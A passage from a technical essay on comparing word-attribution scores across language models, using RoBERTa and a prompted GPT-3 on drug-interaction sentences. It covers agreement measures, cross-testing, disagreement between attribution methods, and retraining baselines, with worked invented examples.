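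1. Score whole words. Models split words into tokens differently, so remove all the tokens of a word together instead of scoring the pieces and adding up. If losing either half of a word ruins it and costs 0.6, the leave-one-out scores of the halves add up to 1.2, although removing the whole word costs only 0.6.
2. Remove words only from the test sentence. The instructions, the demonstrations and the two drug names stay the same. GPT-3's demonstrations need particular care, because a system that retrieves them by similarity may pick new ones for each damaged sentence. A word's score would then include the effect of changing the demonstrations.
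3. Explain the same quantity in both models, such as the log-odds of none against mechanism, whatever label each predicted.
4. Use the same removal operator and the same windows, then repeat the comparison with another operator. Windows that do not overlap can't separate neighbouring words, so they can make models that rely on different words look alike.
5. Keep the raw scores beside the scaled ones. Most measures of agreement ignore the overall size of the scores, just as scaling does.
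6. Report sentences on which the models give the same label separately from those on which they give different labels, and split both groups by the correct label.

Two models can predict the same label but have different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models such as boosted decision trees and logistic regression on 20 datasets. Among pairs of models that made the same prediction, 76.8 percent differed in at least one of their three most important features, and 8.0 percent had none of the three in common. Closely matching attributions are therefore informative even when the predictions are the same, though less so when the sentence contains an obvious cue like "recommended".

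### Measures of agreement

Suppose the two models give word $i$ the scores $a_i$ and $b_i$. Cosine similarity treats each list of scores as an arrow and measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when one model's list of attribution scores is a positive multiple of the other's, and −1 when it is a negative multiple. Pearson's correlation, $r$, is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean from its scores.

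Spearman's and Kendall's correlations use only the order of the words. For $n$ words without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

In Spearman's $\rho$, $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of word $i$ in the two lists. In Kendall's $\tau$, $C$ is the number of pairs of words that are in the same order in both lists, and $D$ is the number that are in opposite orders.

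Other measures use only the $k$ words with the largest absolute scores. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of these words that the two lists have in common. The Jaccard overlap divides the number of common words by the number that appear in either top $k$. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines two stricter versions. Sign agreement counts a common word only if its score has the same sign in both lists, and rank agreement only if it has the same rank.

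Here are invented scores for five words of the grepafloxacin sentence.

| Word | RoBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| "inhibit" | 5 | 4 |
| "metabolism" | 4 | 5 |
| "like" | 3 | 1 |
| "other" | 2 | 3 |
| "may" | 1 | 2 |

The products of each word's two scores add up to 51, and the squares in each list add up to 55, so the cosine is 51/55, or 0.93. The ranks differ by one for four words and by two for "like", so the squared differences add up to 8 and $\rho = 1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. Seven of the ten pairs of words are in the same order in both lists and three are not, so $\tau = (7 - 3)/10 = 0.4$.

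| Measure | These lists | Average if GPT-3's scores were shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 0.6 | 0 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.4 | 0 |
| Overlap of the top two | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rank agreement in the top two | 0 | 0.2 |
| Overlap of the top three | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Sign agreement in the top three | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Jaccard overlap of the top three | 0.5 | 0.46 |

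The same two lists can therefore seem to agree almost perfectly, moderately or not at all, depending on the measure. The cosine of 0.93 is the most misleading figure. Because all the scores are positive, the two vectors point in roughly the same direction whatever order the scores are in, and even a random shuffle gives an average cosine of 0.82. Pearson's correlation removes this effect by subtracting the means, and it is only 0.6. It equals Spearman's here because the scores are the numbers from 1 to 5.

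Overlap also needs to be compared with chance. Two random sets of $k$ words out of $n$ share $k^2/n$ words on average. In a five-word sentence, random top-three lists share 1.8 words on average, so the two shared words here are hardly evidence of agreement. The identical top two are better evidence, since random lists would have the same top two only one time in ten. In a thirty-word sentence, random top-three lists would share only 0.3 words on average, so two shared words would be strong evidence.

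The choice of measure can reverse which of two models ranks as more similar to RoBERTa. Suppose another model gave the five words the scores (5, 2, 4, 3, 1). Its Spearman correlation with RoBERTa is 0.7, higher than GPT-3's 0.6, but it shares only one of RoBERTa's top two words, while GPT-3 shares both. Which model is more like RoBERTa depends on whether the comparison is about the whole list or the most important words.

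Both measures may miss what matters for the claim about phrase-level structure. The invented lists differ most on "like", the word that marks grepafloxacin as a member of a class, but that word is not counted in the overlap of the top two. A researcher interested in list markers should name them in advance and compare their raw scores.

### Ranks and unimportant words

In a long sentence most words have scores near zero, and small errors can reorder them. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with two invented lists of scores for the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." The word "great" scores 1.00 in one list and 0.80 in the other, while the remaining words score between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. Kendall's correlation between the two lists is −0.43, but Pearson's is 0.99.

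Exact ties can also make $\tau$ understate agreement. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) defines $\tau$ so that a tied pair counts as neither agreeing nor disagreeing but is still included in the denominator. If two models both give the same word of five a score of 0.6 and the others zero, their attributions are identical, yet $\tau$ is only 0.4. The tau-b variant corrects for ties.

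Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation instead of Kendall's, and report that it was consistently higher when they compared attribution methods on two kinds of network. The higher values are weaker support than they seem, because the two measures have different scales. For normally distributed scores, $\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, so an $r$ of 0.64 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.44. For one pair of methods on short movie snippets, they found an $r$ of 0.64 and a $\tau$ of 0.43, almost exactly what the formula predicts. On long film reviews, the same two methods had an $r$ of 0.60 and a $\tau$ of 0.28, well below the expected 0.41, so the argument about unimportant words seems to hold there.

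Pearson's correlation has the opposite weakness, because one word with a huge score can determine it almost alone. Two models that both rely on "recommended" would correlate strongly even if they treated every other word differently. For the drug sentences, it would make sense to report Pearson's correlation with and without the top word, along with the top-$k$ overlap and the overlap expected by chance.

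Overlap also depends on $k$. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) points out that it generally rises as $k$ approaches the length of the sentence, and is complete when every word is included. The paper proposes setting $k$ separately for each list to its number of peaks, which are words that score above the list's average and above both neighbours. This suits lists with a few clear peaks, but the two models may then have different values of $k$, and a list with many peaks will overlap more with any other list.

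Whatever the measure, a correlation of 0.6 between two models' attributions is hard to interpret without a baseline for how well attributions correlate when the same model is retrained. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.73 to 0.91 for retrained BERT models.

### Cross-testing

Cross-testing checks whether the parts of an input that matter to one model are enough for the other to classify it, whereas a correlation compares two lists of numbers. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) developed the method for image classifiers. It compared transformers with convolutional networks, which detect local patterns by sliding small filters across the image.

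They computed an attribution map for one network, blurred the image heavily, and then restored its pixels in order of importance according to the map. At each step they recorded how much probability another network gave to the class being explained. The area under that curve is the insertion score $s$, which is high if a few restored pixels are enough. Networks differ in how confident they are in general, so Jiang and colleagues normalised the score:

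$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - b}{t - b}$$

Here $t$ is the evaluating network's average confidence on original images and $b$ is its average on fully blurred ones. If $s$ is 0.50, $b$ is 0.02 and $t$ is 0.82, the normalised score is 0.6. A score of 1 means that the network's confidence, averaged over the whole restoration, was as high as with the full image.

The table gives some of their results on 5,000 images. VGG19 is an older convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T is a newer one that uses design ideas from transformers, and Swin-T is a transformer. DeiT-S-distilled is a transformer trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, a technique called distillation.

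| Source of the map | Tested on VGG19 | Tested on ConvNeXt-T | Tested on Swin-T | Tested on DeiT-S-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Swin-T | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| DeiT-S-distilled | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Networks scored highest on their own attribution maps. Jiang and colleagues plotted 19 networks by how similar their scores were, and the networks fell roughly into five clusters: older convolutional networks, newer convolutional networks, ConvNeXt variants, ordinary transformers and distilled transformers. Distillation moved transformers closer to the convolutional networks.

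The results are also asymmetric. VGG19's maps work well for ConvNeXt-T (0.82), but ConvNeXt-T's maps work poorly for VGG19 (0.65). Jiang and colleagues suggest that older networks use fewer features, most of which newer networks also use. A correlation could not have shown the asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

However, VGG19 may be bad at recognising incomplete images. The normalisation corrects for confidence on full and fully blurred images but not on partly restored ones. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with another attribution method, Score-CAM, VGG19 scored 0.74 on its own maps, while LeViT-256, a distilled transformer, scored 0.84 on them. LeViT-256 can't rely on VGG19's features more than VGG19 does, so part of the score must reflect how well a network classifies images with missing pixels. Restoring pixels in random order would give a baseline for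 each network's performance on incomplete images.

A bad attribution map can also be mistaken for a difference between models. In *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023) kept only the image features that a transformer's attributions marked as important, then gave them to a convolutional network, EfficientNet-B6. Its accuracy fell from 75.9 to 71.9 percent with one attribution method but to 44.2 percent with another, Grad-CAM. The transformer's own accuracy also fell with Grad-CAM, from 89.9 to 58.6 percent, so the Grad-CAM maps were probably poor. A cross-test should therefore always include the score, on the same features, of the model that produced the attributions.

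### Counting partial explanations

Jiang and colleagues also measured how networks combine evidence. They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient explanations, the smallest sets of patches that keep at least 90 percent of the class probability the network gives for the full image. They then deleted patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller sets, or sub-explanations, that kept at least half of that probability.

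| Network | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50-D, a newer convolutional network | 9.9 | 6.0 | 332 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S-distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

A network with many sub-explanations is compositional, meaning that it builds confidence from many parts and loses only a little when one is missing. A network is disjunctive if it needs only a few patches at once and can use any of several combinations. By these counts, Swin-T is compositional, while ResNet50-D and DeiT-S-distilled are disjunctive.

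The averages make the differences look more typical than they are. A set of six patches has only 62 smaller non-empty subsets, so ten such sets can't produce 5,360 sub-explanations. Most of ConvNeXt-T's total must come from images with much larger sets, and Jiang and colleagues note that the networks behave alike on many images. The counts also depend on the removal operator. When they replaced missing patches with zeros instead of a blur, Swin-T's count fell from 7,268 to 1,374, and the ratio of its count to that of ResNet50, an older convolutional network, fell from about 24 to 6.

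Jiang and colleagues traced the difference to the type of normalisation, not to whether a network was a transformer or convolutional. They retrained variants of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network and is common in convolutional networks, instead of the layer normalisation usual in transformers. This cut the number of sub-explanations by about 80 percent in both. A difference between a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted GPT-3 could similarly come from another factor, such as size or pretraining, rather than from fine-tuning or prompting. Finding the cause would require comparing models that differ in only one respect.

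### Carrying both tests over to text

Neither test needs a model's weights once the attributions exist. For the drug sentences, one would replace all removable words with a filler, restore them one at a time in order of RoBERTa's scores, and record GPT-3's output at the start and after each word. A sentence with thirty removable words takes 31 queries. Restoring the words in order of GPT-3's scores and recording RoBERTa's output tests the other direction, and restoring them in a few random orders gives a baseline for each model.

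The none class complicates the normalisation because a good model should already answer none when it sees only fillers, as with the "N/A" prompt used for calibration, so $t - b$ may be close to zero. If the probability of none is 0.90 with every word missing and 0.92 with the full sentence, an insertion score of 0.89 becomes −0.5 and a score of 0.93 becomes 1.5. It would be safer to report unnormalised curves for none pairs, using the log-odds of none against an interaction label.

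High transfer also doesn't prove that two models use the same words. Suppose "inhibit" or "metabolism" alone is enough for either model to make its prediction, but "inhibit" has the higher score for RoBERTa and "metabolism" for GPT-3. Restoring only "inhibit" would still recover GPT-3's prediction. Cross-testing shows that one model's top words are sufficient for the other, but the correlation between their scores can still be low.

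Minimal explanations also work for text. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed a closely related method in *What made you do this?* that finds small subsets of the input that are sufficient for the model to make the same decision. They applied it to text, images and genomic data, and it works with any model that can be queried.

Counting such sets can separate rules that have the same Shapley values, such as the three in the earlier two-word example. A model that needs both words has one minimal set of two words and no sub-explanations. If either word is enough, there are two minimal sets of one word each. If each word adds half, there is one minimal set of two words with two sub-explanations, because each word alone keeps half of the output.

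For ten removable words, the 1,024 queries that give exact Shapley values also give every minimal set. With thirty words, a search that starts from the full sentence and keeps the five best candidates at each length needs at most about 2,200 queries, though it may miss some sets. If the model answers "none" by default, the minimal set for a "none" pair may contain no words, so the count would be more useful on interaction pairs.

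### When attribution methods disagree about one model

All these comparisons assume that the attributions describe each model reasonably well, but different methods often produce different attributions for the same model. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into it. In 86 percent of the responses to a separate online study, practitioners either resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

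Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on several models. For a news classifier, they looked at the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was mostly below 0.1, and the top words of two related gradient methods overlapped by 61 percent, compared with about 25 percent expected by chance. On a dataset that describes criminal defendants by only seven features, they used the top five, which would overlap by 71 percent by chance alone, so some of the apparent agreement there means little.

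If LIME and Shapley values pick out different words for RoBERTa, the difference between RoBERTa and GPT-3 may depend on which method one uses, and this could undermine a comparison of the two models.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, found weak Kendall correlations between most methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but they doubt that a model has one ideal ranking of words. In their heatmaps for one review, nearly every method highlights "technically", although the average correlation is 0.01. They recommend checking explanations against human intuition instead of against each other. That tests plausibility, but accurate attributions for a model that relies on a surface cue should look wrong to people.

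Jukić and colleagues take the opposite view, that a trained model can have only one ranking for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. They reduced disagreement by training models to keep each word's internal representation closer to the word itself. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between methods a training objective. Both may be useful for building new models, but they change the model being explained, and neither is possible with GPT-3.

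*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements to how the methods define things, such as what counts as a missing word, and considers it usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct. For example, when two words are redundant, leave-one-out scores of zero and Shapley values of 0.3 are both accurate because they measure different things about the same model. A model therefore seems able to have more than one accurate ranking of its words.

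Attribution methods can disagree even when they approximate the same quantity. Neely and colleagues compared Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values. On DistilBERT, the Kendall correlation between the two ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 across five datasets, so at least one of them is probably a poor approximation for that model.

Some disagreement may only be about which word in a phrase is marked as important. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) found that in phrases such as "the ships", one gradient method nearly always chose the noun, while another often chose the article. Agreement between methods, on a scale from 0.5 to 1, rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for whole phrases, compared with chance levels of 0.54 and 0.57.

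Those chance levels assume four important tokens per sentence, but the methods could select more. When Kamp and colleagues compared each method with a shuffled version of its own scores, the baselines averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Agreement is only 0.03 above these baselines for both tokens and phrases, so most of the improvement with phrases seems to come from their being easier to match by chance. Merging words into phrases would also hide differences that matter for drug interactions, such as whether a model responds to "like" or to "quinolones".

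Using one method on both models ensures that attribution is defined the same way for each, but the method can still make errors. These errors can differ between models, as the tests with planted cues showed for BERT and an LSTM, or they can be shared, which makes the models look more similar than they are. Kamp and colleagues found that about 10 percent of the top words were punctuation for three gradient methods but not for the others, and suspected that the methods, rather than the model, were the cause. If such a method gives full stops high scores in both RoBERTa and GPT-3, the two models' scores will correlate for that reason alone. Shuffling one model's scores only among words of the same class (nouns with nouns, punctuation with punctuation) would give a stricter chance level for the correlation.

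Researchers should also choose the method before seeing the results. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that someone acting in bad faith can pick whichever explanation suits them, and an honest researcher can do the same without noticing. A second method, also chosen in advance, provides a check. If LIME and Shapley values both show that RoBERTa and GPT-3 agree less on none pairs than on interaction pairs, the finding is unlikely to come from how either method weights damaged texts. It could still come from the removal operator, because both methods leave gaps in the sentence.

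## How far do attributions agree between models in general?

When RoBERTa is fine-tuned twice on the same examples with only the random seed changed, the two models' attributions differ somewhat. Their agreement is the retraining baseline. Suppose the attributions of RoBERTa and GPT-3 have a correlation of 0.5 on a set of drug sentences. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning and prompting lead to different uses of words if the two RoBERTa models correlate at 0.95 on those sentences, but no evidence if they also correlate at 0.5. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues did not measure this baseline, but others have measured it for similar encoders.

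### Two trainings of one classifier

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four datasets of headlines, film reviews and biographies. They trained each classifier twice from the same pretrained encoder, with different random starting values in the output layers. Training changed at most the encoder's last two layers. The two versions gave the same label to between 88 and 98 percent of the test texts. For those texts, the researchers took the quarter of tokens with the highest attribution scores in each version and computed the Jaccard overlap between the two sets. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 14 percent.

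| Method | Two trainings, all encoders | Two trainings, RoBERTa only | Trained against untrained output layers, all encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67 | 61 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 40 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 60 | 29 |

An overlap of 60 percent means the two lists share three quarters of their tokens, and an overlap of 40 percent means they share 57 percent. So with Integrated Gradients, more than four in ten of one RoBERTa model's top tokens are missing from its twin's list. The overlap varies a lot between sentences. Two trainings of BERT both predicted a positive label for a film review that praises a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", but their top tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common. The first model's top tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", while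 the second's included "heart", "suspense" and both pieces of "deftly". On another review, the top tokens were identical.

The last column of the table comes from a second test, in which Zafar and colleagues gave the output layers new random values and did not train them. These classifiers mostly performed very badly. Yet when tokens were ranked by gradient length, their top tokens matched those of a trained classifier as well as two trained classifiers matched each other. Much of that agreement must come from the shared encoder, not from what the classifiers learned about the task. Kernel SHAP better distinguishes trained from untrained classifiers, with an overlap of 65 percent between two trained classifiers and 29 percent when one is untrained. That is encouraging for the 2022 comparison, because LIME also works by removing words. But Kernel SHAP chooses which words to remove at random,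 so some of the disagreement between its two lists may be sampling noise. Running it twice on the same model would measure that noise.

Zafar and colleagues count differences in attributions between training runs as a failure of the attribution methods, because they hold that two nearly equivalent models should have the same attributions. This argument is less convincing for removal methods. Exact Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs for the intact text and for versions with words removed, so two models with identical outputs on all of those texts would have identical scores. But models from two training runs can agree on the label of an intact review and still respond differently when words are missing. The researchers themselves suggest redundancy as one reason. Several words may praise the film, and each model may by chance give more weight to different ones, which would be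 a real difference between the models.

### Punctuation in one run, nouns in another

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) at the University of Louvain used far more training runs. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, they fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French encoder built like RoBERTa, 200 times on the same 8,000 articles to separate news articles from opinion pieces. The seed determined the starting values of the output layers, the order of the training texts and which units the training procedure switched off at random. Accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 percent.

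They scored words with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the tokens. Attributions from different runs had a correlation of 0.15 on one short news text and 0.39 on another. Among the 50 most accurate models, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.47, so the low figures do not come from a few badly trained models. Two texts are a small sample, and the correlations differ enough between them that a baseline measured on one text can't be used for another.

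The heatmaps for three of these runs cast more doubt on the 2022 comparison than the averages do. All three models correctly labelled the same article as news. In two of them, the highlighted tokens were mainly punctuation, conjunctions, quotation marks and the first words of clauses. In the third, they were nouns such as the French words for "parties" and "government". A change of seed was therefore enough to produce this contrast in CamemBERT. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues interpreted a similar contrast, between RoBERTa's response to "(e.g.," and GPT-3's response to words like "binding", as a difference in how the two models use structure.

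Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge that the low correlations may partly reflect errors in relevance propagation. They also suggest that one score per token may be too simple to explain a model that uses many kinds of features. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the share of adjectives and the use of quotation marks. It always reaches the same solution, so its attributions don't change between training runs, but its accuracy was only 88.9 percent.

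### The baseline is lower for a class without marker words

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, investigated which texts have stable attributions. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 models with different seeds and kept a subset with similar accuracy. They then correlated each model's attributions with the average attributions of all the others.

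Their first dataset had 10,000 sentences of ten words. Half contained the name "John", and the other half had "James" in its place, so one word determined the label. The attributions of 100 RoBERTa-base models were almost identical, with nearly all the relevance on the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence before training lowered the agreement slightly. In the next dataset, the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The models could still learn the task perfectly, but the correlation with the average fell to around 0.7 for the class without a marker word.

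This average makes the agreement between individual models look higher than it is. If every pair among $m$ models has a correlation of $r$, and all the models' scores have the same spread, the correlation of one model with the average of the others is

$$\frac{r\sqrt{m-1}}{\sqrt{1+(m-2)\,r}} \approx \sqrt{r} \quad \text{for large } m$$

A value of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two single models. The lower figure is the relevant one for comparing one RoBERTa with one GPT-3 prompt, because each is a single model.

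Even 0.5 is surprisingly high for a class in which no word is evidence for the label. Loncour and colleagues noticed that the higher scores tended to fall at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Models can therefore give high scores to the same positions even when the words there are not evidence for the label.

The none class in the drug data resembles the class without "John". Sentences that state an interaction have marker words such as "inhibit" or "recommended", while many none pairs can be identified only by the lack of wording that connects them. Two trainings of RoBERTa would therefore probably agree closely on interaction sentences and less closely on none sentences. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues found the same pattern between RoBERTa and GPT-3. A single baseline for the whole dataset would hide this difference, so the none class needs its own. The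 analogy is imperfect because some none sentences contain cues, such as the "e.g." that introduces a list.

Loncour and colleagues also compared two realistic tasks. Attributions were more stable when the models separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts (99.8 percent accuracy) than when they separated news from opinion (about 96 percent). The researchers suspect that the vocabulary of the two sciences makes the first task easier, though the two tasks also differ in text length and language. Across all the experiments, word order had the smallest effect on stability and the task had the largest. The baseline for the drug data may well be lower than in Loncour and colleagues' experiments, because classifying drug interactions is hard and RoBERTa trained on only 100 examples, while their models trained on thousands of texts.

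### Training method, pretraining and size

In *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared generative models that translate building regulations into Python scripts. Their leave-one-out scores measure how much leaving out each word of a regulation changes the log probability of the correct script, so the scores explain the same output in every model.

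They trained a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model in three ways. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. Quantized LoRA does the same but stores the original weights at lower precision to save memory. They used quantized LoRA throughout the size comparison.

| Models compared | Mean cosine similarity | Regulations |
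|---|---|---|
| LoRA and quantized LoRA | 0.45 | 79 |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning | 0.29 | 79 |
| Quantized LoRA and full fine-tuning | 0.29 | 79 |
| LLaMA 3B and Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B and Mistral-Small 22B | 0.21 | 15 |
| LLaMA 3B and Mistral-Small 22B | 0.16 | 15 |

The difference between 0.45 and 0.29 is statistically significant, so the training method seems to affect which words matter. But Shi and colleagues did not train any model twice with the same method. If two full fine-tunings with different seeds had a similarity of only 0.3, switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning would have no effect beyond that of changing the seed. It is also unknown how similar unrelated attributions would be. The researchers assume a similarity of zero, but leave-one-out scores are often mostly positive, and then even two shuffled lists have a cosine similarity above zero. The 0.16 may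 be close to that level.

The size comparison is even weaker, because it covers only 15 regulations and the 3B model comes from a different family than the other two. Family does not explain the whole pattern, since the smaller Mistral model agreed more with LLaMA than with the larger Mistral model. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger models learn to pick out decisive details. In a rule on car park headroom, only the 22B model had a high score on the limit of "2.2 metres". Yet script quality hardly improved beyond 7 billion parameters, so models that write about equally good scripts can still have quite different word scores.

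*Explaining Translationese* (Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2022) suggests that pretraining also affects how far attributions agree. The researchers trained versions of BERT to distinguish original German paragraphs from German translations of Spanish speeches. One version started from random weights. Another first learned to predict 108 expert-designed linguistic features, then trained on the same task. Both reached 89.3 percent accuracy, and their Integrated Gradients heatmaps looked very similar. When the researchers froze the second version's weights after the first stage and trained only a new output layer, accuracy fell to 59.6 percent and the heatmaps looked very different.

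A third version started from the publicly available BERT, already trained on a large collection of text, and reached 92.2 percent. Its heatmaps were broadly similar to those of the version trained from scratch, but the peaks fell on different tokens and some scores had the opposite sign. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues also list the 20 tokens with the highest average scores for this version and for the one that had first learned the 108 features. The two lists share three tokens for translated text and one for original German. The publicly pretrained model relied on "nicaragua" and "colombia", while the other relied on "spanien" and "barcelona". Both models used place names as a shortcut, but the one with wider pretraining had more names to use.

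The researchers compared the heatmaps by eye on sample paragraphs, and rare tokens can easily enter or leave a list of 20. Still, the place names show how two models can share a strategy but have few top words in common. GPT-3 and RoBERTa differed far more in their pretraining than these BERT models did, so their attributions could have diverged somewhat even if both had been fine-tuned.

### Different architectures, with a baseline

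Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, measured agreement within and between architectures, though for images. They used six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. For each network, they trained ten versions of a small set of output layers, with different seeds and data splits.

The average correlation between the maps of two versions of the same architecture ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 with LIME and from 0.78 to 0.99 with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Between architectures, agreement was low with LIME and low to moderate with Grad-CAM, even though the researchers first averaged the ten maps of each architecture. Averaging removes much of the chance variation between runs, so differences in seeds can't explain the weak agreement.

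The gap is, however, larger than it would be for fully trained networks. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the pretrained part of each network frozen, so all ten versions of an architecture used exactly the same visual features, which different architectures never shared. Retraining the whole network would probably lower the correlations between versions of the same architecture. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues changed every weight of RoBERTa, so 0.76 to 0.88 is too high a baseline for their model.

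The study's third method, which masks small patches of the image, gave near-zero correlations between architectures, except for 0.35 between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19. Masking took so long that the researchers used only one version of each architecture, so they did not measure agreement within architectures. The near-zero correlations may therefore reflect either real differences between architectures or noise in the maps.

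One result suggests that differences in attributions can reflect differences in the information that models use. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were strongly correlated, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by judging quality. After the researchers removed the part of the authenticity ratings that quality explains, the two VGG networks predicted almost nothing about authenticity, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.03, while the other four networks still had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps also differed most from the rest. However, the VGG networks share a design, which could affect their maps for other reasons.

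### When small models can stand in for large ones

Some models agree closely. Leave-one-out scores take a lot of compute for a large model, so Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, tested whether a smaller model from the same family could estimate them. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a question and about 40 sentences of background text, then measured how much removing each sentence changed the log probability of the model's answer. They repeated this with smaller Llama models, using the 70B model's answer. Over 1,000 questions, the 70B model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the 8B model's and 0.88 with the 1B model's.

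This is much higher than the 0.21 that Shi and colleagues found between two Mistral models. Both studies removed parts of the input and scored the same output in every model, but they differed in two ways that may explain the gap. Shi and colleagues scored single words and fine-tuned each model separately, while Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences and used the models as released. In question answering, one or two sentences usually contain the answer, and any competent model needs them.

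Those few sentences can produce a high correlation almost by themselves. Suppose two models both give a score of 5 to the same two sentences out of 41, and give the other 39 unrelated scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between the models' scores is about 0.93. This isn't a problem for Liu and colleagues, who mainly wanted to find the important sentences, but the correlation is weak evidence that the models agree on the rest.

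When Liu and colleagues used Mistral and Qwen models as stand-ins instead of small Llama models, the approximation still worked but was somewhat less accurate. Shared training data therefore seems to help, which is one more reason to expect lower agreement between RoBERTa and GPT-3 than between models in the same family.

Hu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs*, went further and used small GPT-2 models to choose important words in place of closed models such as ChatGPT. They showed that the key tokens chosen by several open models overlapped more than random choices did on 50 texts. This is weak support, since any models that favour nouns over articles would overlap more than random choices. The comparison also does not test whether the chosen tokens matter to ChatGPT. Replacing GPT-3 with a small open model would let a researcher afford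 more runs, but neither study shows that this would work for single words in a drug sentence.

### Baselines for RoBERTa and GPT-3

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues could have measured part of the baseline with the three RoBERTa models they had already fine-tuned, one on each of their training sets. Computing attributions for all three on the same sentences would have shown how much the scores vary with the training data. Fine-tuning with several seeds on each training set would have shown how much they vary by chance, and would have required only more computing time.

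A user can't retrain GPT-3, so its baseline has to come from varying the prompt. Drawing demonstrations from a new pool of examples is the closest match to using a new training set. Reordering the demonstrations corresponds to changing RoBERTa's seed, which changes the order of its training examples. The wording of the prompt is a third source of variation. Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the demonstrations can change many of a model's labels, so it can probably change the word scores as well.

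Three pools of examples, two wordings and two orders make twelve versions of the prompt. Testing each version on 100 pairs, with about 30 queries per pair, would take about 36,000 queries.

Comparing the attributions from separate runs gives three average correlations for each class: $r_{RR}$ between RoBERTa runs, $r_{GG}$ between GPT-3 runs, and $r_{RG}$ between a RoBERTa run and a GPT-3 run. If the chance deviations of separate runs are independent, dividing by the geometric mean of the two baselines estimates how well the models would agree without them:

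$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{RG}}{\sqrt{r_{RR}\,r_{GG}}}$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Sentences | $r_{RR}$ | $r_{GG}$ | $r_{RG}$ | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
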